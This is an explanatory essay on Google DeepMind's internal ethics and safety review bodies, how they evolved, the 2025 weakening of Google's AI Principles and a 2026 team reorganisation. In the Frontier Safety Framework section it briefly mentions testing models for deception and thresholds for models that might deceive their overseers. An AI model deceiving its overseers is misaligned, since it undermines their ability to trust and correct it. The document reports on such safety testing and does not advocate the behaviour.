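In 2019 some DeepMind researchers complained to Hodson that they had to battle through layers of internal approval before they could submit a paper to a journal or conference. DeepMind held that it had to proceed carefully to avoid scaring the public with the prospect of AGI. Hodson linked this caution to the company's tight control of its press coverage, and warned that it could spoil the academic atmosphere and weaken employees' loyalty.

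The IRC started that year at the earliest, so many of those layers were probably older. The complaint is still relevant to the IRC, because it also reviewed papers. Reviewers can hold up a paper because it might hurt people or because it might embarrass the company, and its authors may not be able to tell which. The delay can also be useful, as when the AlphaFold team stopped to consult biologists about uncertain predictions. By Ibrahim's account, staff welcomed these discussions, and several hundred had signed up for internal sessions on responsible AI by May 2022. But people can enjoy such sessions and still resent waiting for permission to publish.

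Other critics thought companies reviewed too little. *Looking before we leap* (2022), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on eight interviews and on workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions. It concluded that most academic and corporate ethics committees were not equipped for AI. They traditionally looked only at harm to research participants, so they missed projects that used public data or affected people outside the study. Most reviewed a project once, before it began. Many lacked expertise, and the corporate ones were secretive.

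The IRC does well on scope because DeepMind set it up to consider effects on society, and it had the mix of disciplines that the institute recommended. The evidence on timing is thinner. The institute wanted risky projects reviewed at several stages. AlphaFold got attention well before its release, but DeepMind has not shown that the committee returned to it afterwards.

The IRC's apparent lack of outside members is a bigger weakness. The institute wanted committees to include the perspectives of people the research would affect, but it found no lay members or outside experts on any of the corporate committees it spoke to. DeepMind has not mentioned any on the IRC either. The institute worried that employees alone would decide what counted as a risk. Companies could also consult outsiders about particular projects, and one unnamed company told the institute that it had approached more than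 25 experts about a biomedical project. But DeepMind chose when to consult outsiders and whom to ask. McKee sets a stricter standard for the review of human studies, under which no reviewer should stand to gain financially from the results. Employees judging their own company's research would struggle to meet that standard, while HuBREC's outside academics come much closer.

The IRC does worst on openness. The Ada Lovelace Institute heard that companies kept their reviews private to protect trade secrets. Some of that secrecy is reasonable, since a rival could learn what DeepMind was working on from a description of a rejected project. But a yearly count of the projects the committee reviewed, changed and refused would reveal very little. DeepMind had let the Independent Review Panel publish far more about its health business, including the weaknesses that testers found in its systems.

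## What did the Responsibility and Safety Council take over from these bodies?

The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) is very probably the Institutional Review Committee (IRC) under a new name. Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced a renaming, but its descriptions of the two bodies match closely, and it says the RSC was meeting well before the 2023 merger. The main change is that the RSC applies Google's AI Principles, while the IRC applied DeepMind's own Operating Principles. No published document connects the RSC with the ethics board or with DeepMind Ethics and Society (DMES).

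### How the council works

Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page calls the Responsibility and Safety Council a "longstanding internal review group". Its co-chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility. The council evaluates research, projects and collaborations, and advises research and product teams on the company's "highest impact work".

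The company gave a fuller account in October 2023, after the British government asked about its safety practices ahead of an international summit. In Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the review of a model runs roughly as follows:

1. A team called Responsible Development and Innovation works out whether a proposed model, or an update to one, poses ethical or safety risks.
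2. If it might, that team and the developers write an Ethics and Safety Assessment, which covers the model's risks, benefits and planned safeguards. They update it as the work goes on.
3. Leading models also go through tests. For the language models of 2023, these covered harmful content, fairness and inclusion.
4. The RSC considers the assessment and the test results. It then recommends whether to continue developing the model or to deploy it, and on what conditions.

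DeepMind never explained how cases reached the IRC or whether the committee could tell a team to stop. For the RSC, it says that a specialist team sorts the cases and that the council can recommend against going ahead. These recommendations are only advice, and DeepMind has not named a project that the RSC advised against.

The council can also ask for new research. The company credits it with helping to prompt SynthID, a tool that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated material. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, gives another example. Internal reviews of early models that handled images and video as well as text showed that the company had no good way to measure discriminatory bias across different combinations of input and output, such as a picture and a written description of it. Researchers then worked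 on tests for this. Both cases show the review process leading to useful work, but neither shows it delaying a release.

### Is it the same committee?

In 2022, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that the IRC's purpose was to help teams "pioneer responsibly and safeguard against harm". Google DeepMind now uses the same words for the RSC, as did its head of product policy, Belias (2024), in the slide presentation *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*. Ibrahim, who co-wrote the 2022 post, now co-chairs the RSC.

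The dates are also consistent with the RSC and the IRC being the same committee. In October 2023 Google DeepMind, then six months old, wrote that the RSC had been meeting regularly for "more than five years". The council must therefore have started by the autumn of 2018 under some other arrangement. Ibrahim joined DeepMind that year and soon set up her leadership group on the risks of its research. McKee dates the IRC to 2019, but Ibrahim's group met several times before she named it, which could easily explain the difference.

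The new name probably came in the second half of 2023. In June, after an email interview with Ibrahim, TNW still described an "internal review committee" and the Operating Principles. By late October the company was writing about the RSC and the AI Principles. But TNW's description is so close to the 2022 post that the reporter may have relied on it, so the name could have changed earlier.

| | IRC, as described in 2022 | RSC, as described since 2023 |
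|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Projects, papers and collaborations | Research, projects and collaborations |
| Standard | DeepMind's Operating Principles | Google's AI Principles |
| Members | Rotating group of researchers, ethicists, engineers, and safety, security and policy specialists | Rotating group of senior leaders from different teams |
| Chairs | Never named | Ibrahim and King |
| Meetings | Every two weeks | "Regular" |
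| Outcome | Suggested changes, endorsed releases | Recommendations on whether and how to proceed |

The IRC was made up of specialists and the RSC of senior leaders, which is the best argument that the RSC was not simply the IRC renamed. They could have been separate committees, with the RSC growing out of Ibrahim's leadership group and the IRC closing or merging into it. But DeepMind would then have had two committees reviewing much the same work for years, and it does not seem to have mentioned more than one at a time. The difference in membership may also be smaller than it sounds, because a senior leader at DeepMind can also be a machine learning researcher or an ethicist.

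The description no longer mentions papers, so the company no longer promises that the RSC reviews them. "Research" could well include papers, though, so the RSC may still be reviewing them.

### Google's principles in place of DeepMind's

The change of standard in 2023 made little difference to what the company ruled out, because Google's 2018 AI Principles barred almost the same things as the Operating Principles, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. But the RSC was now applying rules that Google set for the whole company and could change.

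It did so on 4 February 2025. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) reports that Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new version, which no longer prohibited weapons or surveillance. Turner, the researcher who resigned over Google's deal with the US military, also quotes an interview in which Hassabis defended the change by saying that the world had become more dangerous and that AI companies needed to work with governments. Hassabis denied that the principles had really changed, saying that the benefits of a project had always had to "substantially outweigh the risk of harm".

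Turner replies that a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. Hassabis was right that the 2018 principles called for weighing a project's benefits against its risks. But they also included a separate list of things Google would not build, and the entries for weapons and surveillance made no exception for projects that promised large benefits. Hassabis left these bans out of his defence, and Google removed them from the principles in 2025.

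This makes the reviewers' job harder, because they may now have to decide whether a particular weapon would do more good than harm, rather than just recognise a weapon, as the old rules required. Turner argues that they cannot do this under the agreement Google signed in April 2026, which lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Google does not learn what the military does with the models, so nobody there can weigh the results. The contract includes a statement that the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but Turner points out that this wording is not binding.

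Internal review at Google still has some effect, though. In February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after submitting a successful entry. Bloomberg, which Turner quotes, saw records showing that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". Turner concedes that the review seems to have had real force.

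It is not publicly known whether the RSC carried out that review or saw the Pentagon agreement. Google also has its own reviewers. Quartz's *Google created a ‘responsible innovation team’* reported in December 2018 that the company had set up three groups to review its uses of AI.

Turner drafted a plan for a different sort of body, in which seven senior staff, reporting to Google's chief scientist, would advise on each military contract. Management could have overruled them, but all of Google's AI employees would have learned of it from a yearly report. Turner says Hassabis sent him to two senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment of the plan. The proposed body would have had no more legal power than the RSC, but Google DeepMind has not described any similar disclosure to employees for the RSC.

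### Release decisions and the Frontier Safety Framework

The IRC mostly appears in the record as a reviewer of research. The RSC also reviews models that Google sells, and the company has described its authority over them in different ways. In 2023 the council made recommendations. *Imagen 3* (2024), the technical report on an image generator, says the council reviews a model before launch "to make release decisions". *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which covers Google's main family of models, says the council "informs release decisions". The Imagen wording may just be imprecise. Google DeepMind's own page describes the council as "advising and partnering with" teams, so most of the evidence suggests that somebody else makes the final decision.

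The council reviews Gemini at least twice. It looks at early assessments of new capabilities while developers are still working on the model, and later at test results for the finished version. The Ada Lovelace Institute had criticised ethics committees for reviewing projects only once, and on this point the council does better than most of the committees the institute studied.

The RSC is also only one of several layers of review. The Imagen developers mention further safety reviews of each application that uses the model. In 2023 Google had a Responsible AI Council of senior executives for novel and high-risk cases. Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) describes expert reviews before launch across the company. A model could presumably satisfy the RSC but not Google's other reviewers, or vice versa.

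The most dangerous capabilities come under the Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures for severe risks from the company's strongest models. Google told the OECD in a 2025 report that the Framework relies on "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model could raise the risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Some levels concern misuse by people, and others concern models that might deceive their overseers. The Gemini 2.5 developers tested for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated machine learning research; and deception. They list these tests separately from the RSC's review, although the council would presumably want the results before advising on a release.

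The thresholds are more specific than "overall harm", but reviewers still have a lot of discretion. Google DeepMind justifies going ahead with a risky model through a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an outside assessment from December 2025, found that the company specified what goes into this argument in more detail than other companies did, including how much the safeguards reduce the risk and how widely it will deploy the model. But it gave no numerical confidence level or safety margin, and no measurable steps for deciding that a risk was acceptable. It also seemed to write the safety case after testing a model's capabilities, while the assessors wanted much of that work done before development.

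One factor in the safety case is what rival models can already do. The company reasons that if those models are equally capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. That is sensible for a single release, but if every laboratory reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

### What came from the ethics board and DMES

Google DeepMind has a second internal body, the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from future AGI systems. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the council, which works closely with the RSC. It existed by April 2024, when *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations* described it as one of the bodies that could request safety research.

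The company has never connected the AGI Safety Council to the 2014 ethics board. They share a subject, and Legg was reportedly a member of both, though his membership of the ethics board is only a rumour. Their powers look very different. The ethics board was supposed to have a contract giving it control of any AGI that DeepMind built, while the AGI Safety Council is a group inside the company whose known activities are safeguarding its work and requesting research. If the old contract is still in force, the council might be the body that would use it, but there is no evidence for this.

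Even less of DMES is visible in the RSC, because DMES was a research unit and never had a review function to hand over. The company still has teams that study the ethics and social effects of AI. Their findings inform its assessments of models, so their work is closer to decisions than DMES's seems to have been. Some of DMES's researchers may have joined those teams, but the company does not trace the RSC to DMES in its accounts of the council.

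### The 2026 reorganisation

In April 2024 Google moved the Responsible AI teams of Google Research into Google DeepMind. Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that he wanted the teams "closer to where the models are built and scaled". In August 2026 the company decided to move a large responsibility team out of Google DeepMind.

When Hassabis stepped down as chief executive on 5 August, Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app. Kavukcuoglu knows the review process well, as the first-named author of the 2022 post on the IRC. But he is now responsible for both the models and a product that depends on them, and Pichai told staff that "we have to accelerate all this work". Pichai and Hassabis did not mention the RSC in their messages, published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

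Later that month Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported, citing an internal email, that Google would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team of about 90 people into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) put the move in early September. King's title suggests that this was her team. The team tested models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and studied chatbots' psychological effects on users, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises the Journal's story.

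Team members feared that their research would become less independent. They also expected to see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, which would make it harder to know what questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but the company refused. Google denied that its safety work would suffer and said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

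Safety testers who are moved out of the organisation that builds the models no longer depend on its managers for promotion. That is a reason to move them to something like an audit department. A lobbying division, however, has its own reasons to prefer reassuring results, because it has to defend the company's models to governments. Pichai's 2024 argument that responsibility staff work better near the developers also counts against the move.

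Safety teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security would stay at DeepMind, and the departing team would keep its access to DeepMind's computers, according to Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an automated news summary and so a weak source.

The effect on the RSC depends partly on whether the people who now write the Ethics and Safety Assessments were among the 90, which Google has not said. If they were, the council gets much of its evidence from a division that reports to someone else. In late November 2026, Google DeepMind's website still listed Ibrahim and King as the RSC's co-chairs and Legg as head of the AGI Safety Council. Either King kept the role after her team moved, or the page was out of date. If she kept it, one of the council's two chairs may now work in the division that runs Google's lobbying.
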